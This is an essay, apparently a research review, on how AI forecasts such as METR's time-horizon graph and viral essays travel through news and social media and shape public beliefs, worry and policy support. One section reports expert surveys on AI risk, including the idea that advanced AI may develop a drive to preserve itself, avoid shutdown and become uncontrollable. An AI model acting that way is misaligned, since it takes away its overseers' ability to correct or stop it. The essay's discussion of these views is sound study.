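Telling people that experts agree can correct their beliefs about expert opinion, but it has less effect on their support for action. In 2024, Bojana Većkalov, Sandra Geiger and colleagues reported an experiment with more than 10,000 people in 27 countries. Participants who learned that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change gave more accurate estimates of the consensus. They also became slightly more convinced and worried, but no more supportive of public action.

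AI forecasters cannot offer a similar figure because specialists disagree about both timelines and risks. People who see experts disagree can find it hard to tell how widespread the disagreement is. In 2016, the psychologist Derek Koehler showed participants how many economists took each side on several questions. Some participants also read one comment from each side. They saw less difference between the questions on which nearly all the economists agreed and those on which they were divided than participants who saw only the numbers. A debate between one worried AI researcher and one sceptic could leave viewers believing that the field is evenly split, whatever the true proportions.

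People's explanations for expert disagreement vary with their education and how much they think they know about the topic. In 2017, Nathan Dieckmann and colleagues asked Americans why experts might disagree about 56 forecasts on various subjects. People with little education or self-reported knowledge of a topic were most likely to think some of the experts were incompetent. The most educated were most likely to say the world is complex and hard to predict, while those who said they knew more about the topic tended to blame financial or ideological bias. Following AI closely may therefore make people more suspicious of experts without helping them judge which ones are right.

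People can shift toward one side after hearing both. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed 89 people who attended a talk and a two-sided discussion at Harvard. Their median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe, if AI develops unimpeded, rose from 50% before the event to 70% after it. Those who knew least about the subject changed their estimates most.

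The attendees had chosen to come and were already very worried. There was no comparison group, so the survey can't separate the effect of the talk from that of the discussion. It also can't show whether the change lasted. Still, it suggests that a single event can substantially change people's views on a question that specialists have debated for years.

### Why AI experts disagree

Experts disagree partly because they imagine different kinds of AI. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI researchers and engineers and found two clusters of opinion. One group saw AI as a tool that people can control, and tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch them off, and that warnings of catastrophe are exaggerated. The other saw advanced AI as an agent that may develop a drive to preserve itself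 and become uncontrollable.

Opinions also differed by profession. Safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57 when asked whether catastrophic risks are overstated, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). A journalist could therefore find an expert to support almost any position by choosing which profession to ask.

Yet the two groups' views partly overlap. Across the whole sample, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% thought those risks were overstated. At least 20% of the experts must have agreed with both statements, since the two figures add up to 120%. A reporter could quote any of these experts as a sceptic or as a worried scientist.

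Field suggests that much of the scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. Only 21% of the experts surveyed knew the concept of instrumental convergence well or fairly well, the idea that systems with very different goals would share subgoals such as avoiding shutdown. Among experts familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI that is more capable than people), 15% thought that people could always switch off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the others.

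People may also study AI's risks because they are already worried about AI. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the view that risks are overstated was modest (0.23). Safety researchers had gaps in their knowledge too, knowing less than the others about some standard machine-learning concepts.

The sample also doesn't reliably show how many experts hold each view. Only about 10% of the people Field contacted responded, and about ten respondents were safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship that supported the survey. Some answers may also have changed since the survey, including those of the 42% who thought AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about.

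Field tested whether arguments would change experts' minds by having them read one of four texts. Three warned about advanced AI or other technologies, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. One short text is a weak test of whether better knowledge would reduce disagreement, and only 87 people reached that part of the survey. Still, the result gives little support to the idea that the sceptics are unconvinced only because they haven't heard the arguments.

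## How news and social media pass forecasts on

Most people hear about an AI forecast from a journalist, a friend or a stranger's post, after several other people have shortened it. Someone picks one result from many and writes a headline, leaving out the qualifications. A well-known person may then endorse the result, and others may redraw the chart or change its caption. Repetition makes the short version familiar. All of this happened to METR's time-horizon graph.

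### How METR's graph spread

METR released the graph on March 19, 2025, in a technical paper and a shorter post, both titled *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. Parts of the post already left out some qualifications. It opened by predicting that within five years AI agents would independently complete many software tasks that take people days or weeks. Further down, it referred to "week-long tasks" and, by the end of the decade, "month-long projects", without mentioning software or a 50% success rate. The paper allowed for more error, putting the post's opening prediction at under a decade even if the measurements were wrong by a factor of ten.

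Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis praised the paper's careful warnings but complained that METR's post and tweets had dropped them. The complaint is only partly fair, because the post also warned that the best agents could not carry out substantial projects alone or reliably do the work of a remote executive assistant. But those warnings were much less likely to spread than the claim of a doubling every seven months. Marcus and Davis quote a social media post predicting that within 12 months AI would do a reasonable job on most of the messiest intellectual tasks that take over an hour, although METR had mostly tested tidy tasks, on which AI does better.

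*Nature* covered the release the same day under the headline *AI could soon tackle projects that take humans weeks* (Lovely, 2025). Some researchers were wary of long-term predictions, according to the line below, but people who saw only the headline missed this caveat. "Projects" is also broader than the software tasks METR had tested.

A single report can produce headlines with different emphases. The title of METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, put rapid improvement first. The headline of Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) led with the models' lag on tasks that need judgement, then mentioned the rapid gains. Faisal's headline was that AI could finish a week of human work. All three had a basis in METR's results, but each would leave a different impression on someone who read no further.

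By spring 2026, the graph had reached a much wider audience. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), a reprint of a *New York Times* story, describes Wall Street investors studying it for signs that the boom was speeding up or slowing down. Optimists used it to argue that AGI was close, while people who fear AI used it to warn that catastrophe was close. Company bosses changed strategy because AI might eventually replace whole departments. The reporter wrote that it was perhaps only a slight exaggeration to say the graph was holding up the global stock market. The story names no investor who bought or sold because of the graph, so this is an impression. There is even less evidence about politicians, apart from the link Nguyen and Fithian draw to Senator Bernie Sanders.

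The *New York Times* story also contains two of the common misreadings. It says the graph shows the length of task that AI can complete "reliably", although METR's main figure is for a 50% success rate. It also introduces the graph as showing how long agents can work before getting stuck, but the hours measure how long the tasks take people. The reporter had spent an afternoon at METR's office and lists several things the graph does not measure, so even a careful journalist can make these mistakes.

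Quotations from experts can make a result seem to support more than it does. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026), a Sky News story from February, reports near the top that AI is getting "twice as good" roughly every seven months. Doubling the time horizon is a much smaller improvement than "twice as good" suggests. The story then quotes a METR researcher who expected the future to be "totally insane and chaotic", and adds that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, regularly predicts ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution in a tenth of the time. Neither prediction follows from the graph, but both appear before the story explains that a 50% success rate means failing as often as succeeding.

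The same story later goes too far the other way, suggesting that progress "could just as easily be slowing down". METR's Joel Becker had told Sky News that the group was increasingly nervous about its measurements because the range for Claude Opus 4.6 was so wide. But at the long-run pace, the horizon would have grown from just under five hours for Opus 4.5 to only a little over six by the time Opus 4.6 came out. Most of the 5-to-66-hour range for Opus 4.6 was above that, so the result pointed more to faster progress than to slower.

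People who retell a result at third or fourth hand can misstate what it measures. The blog post *Measuring the AI Boom* (2026) presents the graph as showing how long AI agents can "stay focused" on real-world tasks before they "derail". AInauten's *This is the most misunderstood graph in AI*, a summary of an *MIT Technology Review* article about misreadings of the graph, calls it a bar chart of how many hacking and self-replication tasks a model can solve.

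A chart can also go viral without showing what it measures. In August 2026, Elon Musk posted one with the caption "AI is a supersonic tsunami". The chart's blue bars grew between July 2023 and July 2026, but it had no vertical axis (Novak, 2026, *No One Knows What the Hell Elon Musk's AI Graph Means*). The bars could have represented spending, data centres or test scores. An arrow labelled "it's so over" pointed to the low bars of late 2024, apparently to mock people who had written AI off, and viewers could understand that joke without knowing what the bars measured.

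### Corrections and memes

METR has tried to correct these misreadings. It published its note on limitations in January 2026 and a page answering common questions in February. The published version of the paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), adds "Software" to the title, but the broader title had already been circulating for months.

In its February 2026 explainer, *MIT Technology Review* called the time-horizon plot "the most misunderstood graph in AI". METR staff told the magazine that caveats tend to disappear as their results spread, whatever they do to include them. Their experience suggests that adding caveats to the original is not enough, because the people who pass a chart on decide which caveats to keep.

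Thompson (2026), in *The Most Important Chart in AI Is Also the Most Misunderstood*, offers an explanation based on Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Thompson argues that a measure that becomes a meme "gains in popularity what it forfeits in precision", because people attach meanings to it that its makers did not intend. METR's numbers can stay just as accurate when this happens, even as people draw worse conclusions from them. This differs from the problem that would arise if AI companies trained models specifically to do well on METR's tasks, which would make the horizons themselves less informative.

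Thompson's article shows how a number can still be reported after it has been corrected. Published on March 17, it mentions METR's February announcement that Anthropic's latest model could complete computing tasks that take people "more than 14 hours", without giving the success rate. Two weeks earlier, on March 3, METR had corrected the statistical mistake described in its *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), and on March 5 *I underestimated AI capabilities again* gave the horizon as about 12 hours. The difference hardly matters when the range is so wide, but the old figure appeared in an article about misunderstandings of the graph, for which Thompson had spoken to METR's staff. People who had only seen a screenshot were even less likely to hear of the correction.

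### Two viral essays

In February 2026, two essays carried predictions of rapid change to far more people than would read a technical report. One was "Something Big Is Happening," published on February 9 by Matt Shumer, who runs a company that makes an AI writing assistant. The essay included METR's data, according to VibeCodeHQ's *Matt Shumer's 'Something Big Is Happening' Went Viral*. Shumer compared the moment to February 2020, just before most people understood what COVID-19 would do. Mediaite's *Glorified Ad or Grave Warning?* reports that he said AI was already replacing human workers and advised readers to get their finances in order.

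The comparison is a poor guide to speed, because COVID-19 cases doubled within days and time horizons take months.

The essay had over 20 million views on X within a day and 65 million within two, according to *"Something Big Is Happening" Is Worth Reading, Not Swallowing Whole*. By the end of the month, Fortune (2026) put the total at 85 million. Far fewer people probably read all 5,000 words, since X counts a view whenever a post appears on someone's screen.

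*Fortune* republished the essay and later ran a rebuttal. Chilson and Frazier (2026), in *Something big is happening in AI*, agreed that AI can complete complex tasks at record speeds but called the essay's tone and other conclusions irresponsible. Another critic pointed out that Shumer had a financial interest in AI hype. Shumer gave a milder version on CNBC, where he said his "core message" was that workers should start using and experimenting with AI, according to Wikipedia's *Something Big Is Happening*.

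The second essay, "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", appeared on Sunday, February 22. Citrini Research, a small firm, and Alap Shah wrote it as a financial memo from June 2028. In the story, AI agents rapidly replace software engineers, financial advisers and middle managers. Well-paid workers lose their salaries and stop spending, and some default on their mortgages. Unemployment reaches 10.2%, and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, falls 38% from its peak. The essay also describes "ghost GDP", output that enriches the owners of computing power but never reaches ordinary consumers.

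An essay by Citrini Research unsettled markets one Monday, when the S&P 500 fell 1% and the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell 1.7%, according to City AM's *Citrini Research report rattles markets as AI fears deepen tech sell-off*. Citrini Research had called the essay a "scenario, not a prediction". Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this might have been the first market dip caused partly by a self-published work of fiction.

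Financial journalists disagreed about how much of the fall the essay caused. TheStreet's *Global Intelligence Crisis Takes the Market Down* called it the primary reason. FXStreet's *Citrini’s AI doom report sees software, payment stocks tumble* (2026) wrote only that people partly blamed it, while City AM also mentioned uncertainty over trade and pressure from new AI tools. The best evidence for the essay's influence is that shares in software, payments and delivery companies fell, while those in retailers and drug companies, which seemed less exposed to AI, held up. This suggests that fear of AI played a part, but the new tools could also have produced this pattern.

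The scenario could affect prices by making investors take a small risk more seriously, even if they did not believe the scenario itself. If the S&P 500 would lose 38% in such a crisis, a 1% fall could mean that investors thought the crisis about 2.6 percentage points more likely than before (1 ÷ 38). The Irish Times' *Wall Street’s latest AI jitters reveal a nervous market* (2026) described the reaction mainly as a sign of how anxious investors already were.

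Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, published a rebuttal within days. Its analyst Frank Flight used current economic data to argue against the scenario, according to another article in Fortune (2026). Such data can show that a crisis has not begun, but they are weaker evidence about what more capable AI might do by 2028.

Krugman, in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, compared the episode to the 1938 radio drama *The War of the Worlds*, which presented a Martian invasion as live news and reportedly caused a panic. Historians have since argued that newspapers greatly exaggerated that panic. Journalists covering an alarming AI story can likewise exaggerate how much it alarmed people.

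### Stories that AI had stalled

News coverage can also make progress look slower than it is. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, more than two years after GPT-4, and many people who had expected a leap were disappointed. *The New Yorker* published an article titled "What If A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?"

GPT-5's improvement looked larger or smaller depending on which earlier model it was compared with. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a thread on the forum LessWrong, lists METR's 50% time horizons as 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, 1 hour 50 minutes for Grok 4 (released a month earlier) and 1 hour 32 minutes for OpenAI's o3 (released in April).

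| Comparison | Earlier horizon | GPT-5's horizon is longer by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (July 2025) | 110 minutes | 1.2 |
| o3 (April 2025) | 92 minutes | 1.5 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 4 minutes | 34 |

GPT-5's gain over o3 took a little under four months, a rate of one doubling about every six and a half months. That put GPT-5 almost exactly on METR's long-run trend. OpenAI had released several models between GPT-4 and GPT-5, so people who had been using the latest ones saw only the last small improvement.

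Some specialists were disappointed too, but for a different reason. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) described having seen a reasonable case for very fast progress that year, perhaps an eight-hour horizon by August, which did not happen. But Greenblatt calculated that horizons had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 historically, so progress was still about 50% faster than the historical rate. A journalist who quoted only the disappointment could give readers the impression that progress had stalled.

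Results over the next few months did not support the idea of a plateau. Opus 4.5 reached about twice GPT-5's time horizon in November 2025, and Opus 4.6 more than doubled Opus 4.5's in February 2026.

In the month GPT-5 was released, a misleading statistic spread that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots were failing. It came from a study associated with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Wiblin (2026) calls it a myth and says that *Forbes*, Axios, *The Hill*, the *Harvard Business Review* and dozens of others repeated it, and that it contributed to a fall in technology shares. The study reported that 20% of organisations had tried a custom-built AI tool in a pilot and 5% had put one into use, so about a quarter of those that ran a pilot succeeded. Even an accurate failure rate would not have shown whether the technology had stopped improving, because it would have measured how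 well companies were using AI.

The Star reports that sceptics also treated the result of a 2025 METR trial as proof that the revolution in coding was mostly hype. Software developers in the trial thought AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but they were 19% slower. In February 2026, METR estimated that the tools were by then probably making developers about 20% faster. The first result may well have been correct for the developers and tools in the trial, but people who kept repeating it in 2026 were describing older technology.

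### What studies of AI news have found

For years, researchers who analyzed news content mostly concluded that the press was too enthusiastic about AI. A research review described in the Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* found that industry sources tended to lead coverage, which was largely positive and often treated AI as an economic story.

More recent studies have found less hype. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) analysed 208 articles about AI that three leading American newspapers published between July 2021 and June 2022, shortly before ChatGPT's release. Three trained coders recorded 40 features of each article, including its sources and whether it emphasised benefits or drawbacks. They coded grand or extremely positive expectations as hype, and statements that AI had fallen short of earlier expectations as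 disappointment.

Most articles contained neither hype nor disappointment, and disappointment was the more common of the two. Benefits dominated 46% of the articles and drawbacks 37%. The most common drawback, mentioned in 53%, was that AI did not work well enough. Only five articles mentioned massive job losses, the central fear in Citrini's essay four years later. Readers of these newspapers had therefore heard a good deal about AI's limitations shortly before ChatGPT appeared.

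The tone varied sharply depending on who was quoted. Vicsek and colleagues counted people as "invested" if they had a stake in the AI product being discussed, including university researchers developing it.

| Sources in the article | Articles | Mainly benefits | Mainly costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only invested people | 52 | 71% | 21% |
| Invested people and others | 115 | 46% | 32% |
| No invested people | 41 | 12% | 71% |

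This does not prove that the sources determined the tone, since a reporter covering a new product will naturally interview its makers, while one covering a scandal may look for critics. But people from companies appeared in 155 of the 208 articles and activists in only eight. Hype language was usually limited to a sentence or two linked to people from industry.

Other studies also find that coverage is mixed. *Less hype, more drama*, from the University of Manchester, reports that American, Dutch and Brazilian newspapers from June 2020 to September 2023 were more critical than people had assumed. *Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media* covers 18,032 English-language articles from 2022 to 2024. Some described AI as if it had a human mind, but this framing was not dominant, and it varied more between outlets than between regions.

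Business coverage may be more positive. Constructive Institute's *AI in Danish Business Media Coverage in 2025* (2026) hand-coded 498 articles about AI in Danish companies and classed 47% as positive and 32% as neutral. The institute recommended giving more space to AI's limitations and to companies that do not use it. Articles about companies adopting AI are likely to be more favourable than AI news in general, so the figures do not represent all Danish coverage.

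News coverage also concentrates on a few companies. *OpenAI owns the AI conversation* (2026), by the media-monitoring firm Carma, examined 12,000 articles from 2025. OpenAI received 22% of the coverage of AI companies, and Anthropic received 4%. This may help explain why GPT-5's modest gain shaped public impressions of progress more than the larger gain Anthropic made three months later.

An article's tone does not show whether it reports a forecast accurately. An enthusiastic article can state METR's success rate and error range, which a sceptical one might omit. Large studies can miss this distinction, especially if they look only at headlines. For example, *The Artificial Intelligence Narrative* measured the sentiment and themes of 20,581 headlines from August 2024 to July 2025. A headline may be all that many people read, but it cannot show whether the article explained the forecast correctly.

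None of these studies measured what readers came to believe. Vicsek and colleagues note that audiences rarely just adopt the slant of a news story, and that their reactions depend on education, values and experience of the subject. View counts are also poor evidence of belief, because people share essays to mock them too. The fall in share prices after Citrini's scenario is evidence only of how investors reacted, and they may have sold without believing it, because they expected other investors to panic.

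## What forecasts do to people's worries and policy views

A forecast that AI will soon replace many workers can change when people expect this to happen, how much they worry about it, which policies they support, or what they do, and any of these can change without the others. Someone who moves their expected date from 2050 to 2035 has little reason to worry about their own job if they plan to retire in 2032. A worried person may doubt that any policy would help, and a person who supports a policy may do nothing to promote it.

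### The same event in 2026, 2030 or 2060

In March 2024, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether forecasts with earlier dates make people more concerned. They surveyed 2,440 American adults, randomly assigned to four groups. A control group read no forecast. The other three groups read that experts expected "transformative AI" to cause job losses, with the date given as 2026, 2030 or 2060. The texts described machine learning and robotics replacing people in many professions, including software engineers, legal clerks, teachers and nurses.

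Participants then estimated when AI would automate their own jobs and other people's. They also rated their confidence in these estimates, their worry about job loss, and their support for policies such as retraining, limits on automation and a universal basic income (regular payments to everyone).

According to the abstract in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), shorter timelines generally did not increase concern about job loss or support for any of these three policies. When Menon and Zhang combined the three forecast groups, they found more concern about technological unemployment than in the control group, but no difference in policy views. People who had read a forecast predicted automation somewhat sooner, but the change was too small to matter much.

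Other accounts of the study give a different impression. UC Merced's press release, *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), says that shorter timelines made people "slightly more anxious", but later says that only the 2060 text significantly raised worry about job loss. ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears* reports that the 2060 text caused more worry than the 2026 one.

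These accounts probably mix up comparisons between each text and no text with comparisons between the texts. If the four groups were equal, each had 610 people, and an effect would have to reach about 0.11 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers vary) to be statistically significant. Suppose, hypothetically, that the 2060 text raised worry by 0.13 and the 2026 text by 0.08. Only the 2060 text would have a significant effect, but the gap of 0.05 between the two could easily be due to chance. A significant result for 2060 alone therefore does not establish that the later date was more alarming. The safest summary is the abstract's, that reading a forecast raised concern and an earlier date did not generally raise it further.

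According to ScienceBlog, the worry was about losing a job within the next decade. Someone who took the 2060 date literally would have had little reason to worry more about the next ten years. If the 2060 text did increase this worry, people were probably reacting to the idea of AI replacing nurses and engineers, regardless of the date.

The study can't rule out small differences between the dates. With 610 people in each group, it could reliably detect only differences of at least about 0.16 standard deviations between two texts.

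Menon and Zhang drew on construal level theory, the theory that people think about distant events abstractly and near ones concretely. Moving a danger closer in time should therefore make it feel more real. But the theory also treats unlikely events as psychologically distant. Changing the date from 2060 to 2026 brings job losses closer but may also make them seem much less likely, so the two effects could cancel out.

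### Why an earlier date may not matter

Menon and Zhang suspected that people found the 2060 forecast more credible than the 2026 one. Disbelief would explain why participants' expected dates hardly changed, and some may have rejected the near date because it was unwelcome, as in Meikle's experiments. But Menon and Zhang did not test how credible participants found the forecasts. Disbelief also doesn't explain why the forecasts as a whole raised concern without changing policy views.

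Another possibility is that people had already made up their minds about policy. Karger and Kuusela (2026) found that the American public already supports retraining, a job guarantee and a universal basic income, which leaves less room for a forecast to increase support.

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) found that policy views could still change. The study surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. In the control group, 66% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs and 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The other participants each read a three-paragraph statement about AI and automation from a fictitious politician. The statement was optimistic, pessimistic or balanced, and promised policies to match. Participants had to answer questions about the text correctly before they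 could continue.

| Statement | Want politicians to intervene | Mention job losses in their reasons | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 points | −2.9 points | −3.0 points |
| Balanced | +4.0 points | +5.5 points | −3.5 points |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 points | +12.1 points | No significant change |

The changes are relative to the control group. People's views changed most when a statement contradicted what they already believed. For example, the pessimistic statement increased concern about job losses mainly among people who started out optimistic.

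An average can also hide changes in opposite directions. If support rises by 5 points in half the population and falls by 5 points in the other half, the average change is zero. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) gave Americans and Germans scientific information about how automation was likely to affect work. The information reduced their concerns, but it raised demand for some policies among people with one set of prior beliefs and lowered it among others. Menon and Zhang's policy results could hide similar opposing changes.

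People may also accept a forecast without seeing it as a matter for government. In focus groups reported in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), participants cared a great deal about jobs but rarely linked political action to the risk their own jobs faced. They often thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position.

The statements used by Battiston and colleagues included promises of specific policies, which supplied this missing link and may be why they changed views when Menon and Zhang's texts did not. The larger sample and the compulsory questions could also explain the difference. But all three statements, including the optimistic one, slightly increased support for regulation, redistribution and education, so they did little to direct people towards particular remedies.

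Information about automation may affect people's policy views more clearly when it concerns their own occupation. Golin and Rauh told workers how likely automation was to eliminate jobs in their occupation. This information changed workers' preferences for taxation and handouts and made them more likely to say they would join a union. Most of the effect came from workers who learned that their risk was higher than they had thought. Battiston and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Anelli and others, in which workers watched videos of AI performing the most frequent core task of their occupation. The videos affected support for automation taxes and AI regulation, but not for ordinary redistribution.

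People don't always need to feel personally threatened to change their policy views, though. The political statements changed demand for intervention without significantly changing how likely people thought they were to lose their own jobs. *Rage against the machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2025) also studied how experience with generative AI affects policy preferences, and Haslberger concluded that people consider more than self-interest. But the researchers collected their data in mid-2023, and University of St.Gallen's *Does AI change what people expect from government* notes that perceived personal risk may grow as companies use AI more widely.

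### A two-minute video with a large effect

A short message can have a large effect, so the brevity of the texts may not explain the weak results. In November 2025, Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (*Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, 2026) showed 2,000 American and British managers one of three videos of about two minutes. One summarised evidence that AI could displace workers, another evidence that it raises productivity, and the third gave neutral facts about AI companies.

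The displacement video reduced managers' intentions to adopt AI or advocate its use by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. About two in three managers who saw it scored below the control group's average, compared with half of the control group. The productivity video had no significant effect on average, although it made managers who knew little about AI more willing to advocate its use.

The displacement video probably had such a large effect because managers had not expected its message and could act on it at work without waiting for government action. Before watching it, over 70% of them felt positive about AI, and only 13% expected it mainly to displace workers. Afterward, they saw fewer benefits in AI and more risks.

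Managers' staffing intentions also fell, by 0.2 standard deviations, so a wish to protect jobs cannot fully explain the forecast's effect. The beliefs that Merritt and colleagues measured could not explain this fall. Managers may have become more cautious about any change to their teams, which would fit the finding that those who had planned to hire reacted most strongly.

The video presented evidence about AI's effects on work but didn't predict a date for AGI, so a forecast of earlier AGI might not have the same effect. The result still shows that one short message can substantially change what people say they will do.

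### Extinction warnings and present harms

Some critics argue that warnings about human extinction distract people from harm AI is already doing, such as biased decisions and misinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three online experiments between February and June 2024. Of the 10,800 participants, 1,500 were British and the rest American.

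Participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI's existential risks, immediate harms or benefits. A control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in tone would not affect the results. In the first experiment, participants then judged whether AI was capable of causing various outcomes. In the second, they rated how likely and how serious the outcomes were, and in the third they judged all three.

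The headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing such risks, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capability to cause immediate harm also rose, by 0.18 and 0.12 points, although the 0.12-point increase could be due to chance.

The best evidence of distraction came from the second experiment, in which people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests (p = 0.051). They had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so without the correction, three or four would be expected to pass the 5% threshold even if the headlines had no effect. In the third and largest experiment, the impact rating was 0.11 points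 higher, a difference that could also be due to chance.

Hoes and Gilardi's results make it unlikely that a few alarming headlines greatly reduce readers' concern about current harms. But participants rated each risk separately, so they could worry more about all of them, whereas a legislature with time for only one AI bill has to choose which risks to address. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments leave open how such warnings affect funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

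When people do have to choose between messages, those about extinction do badly. In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues, who work for campaign and policy organisations, asked 1,063 Americans to compare 18 messages about AI risks, three on each of six themes. Each question showed four messages, and respondents picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best on average, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk came last.

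This ranking is compatible with Hoes and Gilardi's finding that extinction headlines raise concern, because a message can have an effect and still be less compelling than the alternatives. The ranking doesn't show that the highest-ranked messages would lead anyone to act.

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. They did not test these explanations in their survey. Personal relevance can't be the whole reason, since people aged 65 and over responded most strongly to the messages about jobs and children, although many had presumably retired. Messages about children also did well with people who had none. Job losses and harm to children may be easier to picture, even when they happen to someone else.

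### From intentions to behaviour

Surveys can overstate how many people will act. In the experiment by Battiston and colleagues, almost 43% of participants said they would sign one of three petitions on Change.org, but only about 3% of the sample did. The polling company did not allow a link to the petition until the end of the survey, which probably reduced the number of signatures. The researchers also could not match signatures to the statements people had read, so they could measure only how the statements affected stated willingness to sign.

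The pessimistic statement increased demand for government action but didn't make people more willing to sign. The optimistic and balanced statements made people less willing to sign, mainly those without clear prior views. Battiston and colleagues think this helps explain why politicians have been slow to campaign on AI, since people might agree with a speech about it without acting.

Golin and Rauh found a similar gap in people's own plans. Workers who learned their risk of losing their jobs wanted different taxes and government payments but were no more likely to plan to retrain or change occupation. The focus groups suggested the reverse, since participants had talked more about retraining than politics. People may consider retraining the responsible answer without intending to do it. A better test would record an actual choice. *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences* (Bottan and Preuss, 2026)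 describes a planned experiment with 1,500 participants, some of whom would watch a video about technology replacing workers. One outcome is whether participants opt in to upskilling.

Economic forecasts can affect behaviour more directly, because a person who fears a recession can save more without anyone else acting. In 2020, the economists Christopher Roth and Johannes Wohlfart reported an experiment in which Americans saw professional forecasts of the chance of a recession. Participants revised their expectations for the economy and their own finances, and adjusted their spending plans and stock purchases.

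Exaggerated fears of AI could lead workers to spend less even if they keep their jobs. *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026) found that the average American worker saw a 20% chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years. Job postings and layoffs in the most exposed occupations had not responded significantly to AI's spread. The paper also cites earlier evidence that workers change their spending when they expect layoffs, even before any happen.

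It is harder to influence people with climate messages because one person's vote or choices make little difference to the outcome. In an experiment by Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues, for example, telling people about the scientific consensus did not increase their support for public action. An AI forecast may resemble an economic forecast when it leads someone to save money or delay a purchase, and a climate forecast when the only useful response is a new law.

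### One text and years of news

A survey experiment measures the effect of one more message on people who have already heard many. Even the control group has seen headlines about AI and jobs, so a small difference between groups does not mean that all those headlines together had little effect.

Suppose a person reads one article a week, and each raises their support for a policy by 0.3 points on a 100-point scale. A year of articles would add almost 16 points if the effects lasted, but the total would level off at about 2 points if each effect halved every month. An experiment with a few hundred people per group would almost certainly miss an effect of 0.3 points, and it would need a later survey to show whether the effect lasted.

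Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of their participants again about two months later and found that the groups no longer differed in their demand for government action. The statements' effect may have worn off, but news could also have brought the control group's views into line with the others'. About 40% of respondents reported reading at least one article or blog post on AI or automation. Between the two surveys, Donald Trump won the US election and the German government collapsed, so people had other reasons to reconsider what they wanted from politicians.

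Experience at work may shape worries more than any text does. Hartley and colleagues found that American workers who used AI for ten more hours a week than others in similar occupations and demographic groups rated their chance of losing their job to it 3.2 percentage points higher. They suggest that people learn what AI can replace by watching it do their work. But the study did not assign workers to use AI, so those whose tasks are easiest to automate may both use it more and have better reason to worry.

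Forecasts can also affect people who never see them. A politician may campaign on AI or an employer may stop hiring because of a prediction, and voters may then react to the campaign or the lost jobs. An experiment that shows texts to isolated individuals cannot measure these indirect effects.

A Japanese experiment that began in August 2026 should provide better evidence on whether effects last. Okubo and Wagner (2026), in *Beliefs about AI Exposure and the Demand for Redistribution*, planned to show half of about 9,000 people a published estimate of the share of Japanese workers in jobs highly exposed to AI. All participants first give their own estimate, and earlier surveys recorded many of their policy views. About four months later, the researchers will ask about beliefs and policies again without repeating the information. They expect about 6,300 people to answer, enough to detect a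 lasting difference of about 0.07 standard deviations.

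## What the public expects, compared with experts and with events

Surveys asking when the public expects AGI get answers ranging from very soon to never, depending on the question. In 2023, the Sentience Institute, an American research group, asked US adults, without defining AGI, how soon it would arrive. The median answer was two years. In a Swedish survey, most respondents did not expect AI ever to do all jobs as well as people do.

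Americans and Swedes may disagree, but differences in how the questions were worded could explain much of the gap. Someone impressed by ChatGPT could call it nearly AGI and still doubt that a machine will ever nurse patients as well as a person can. Asking how soon something will arrive also suggests that it will. Whether the American forecast was right depends on the definition of AGI. If existing AI already counts, as argued in the February 2026 *Nature* article, the median respondent did well. Under LEAP's definition, which requires AI to outperform top professionals in every desk job, two years was too soon.

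### How wording changes the answer

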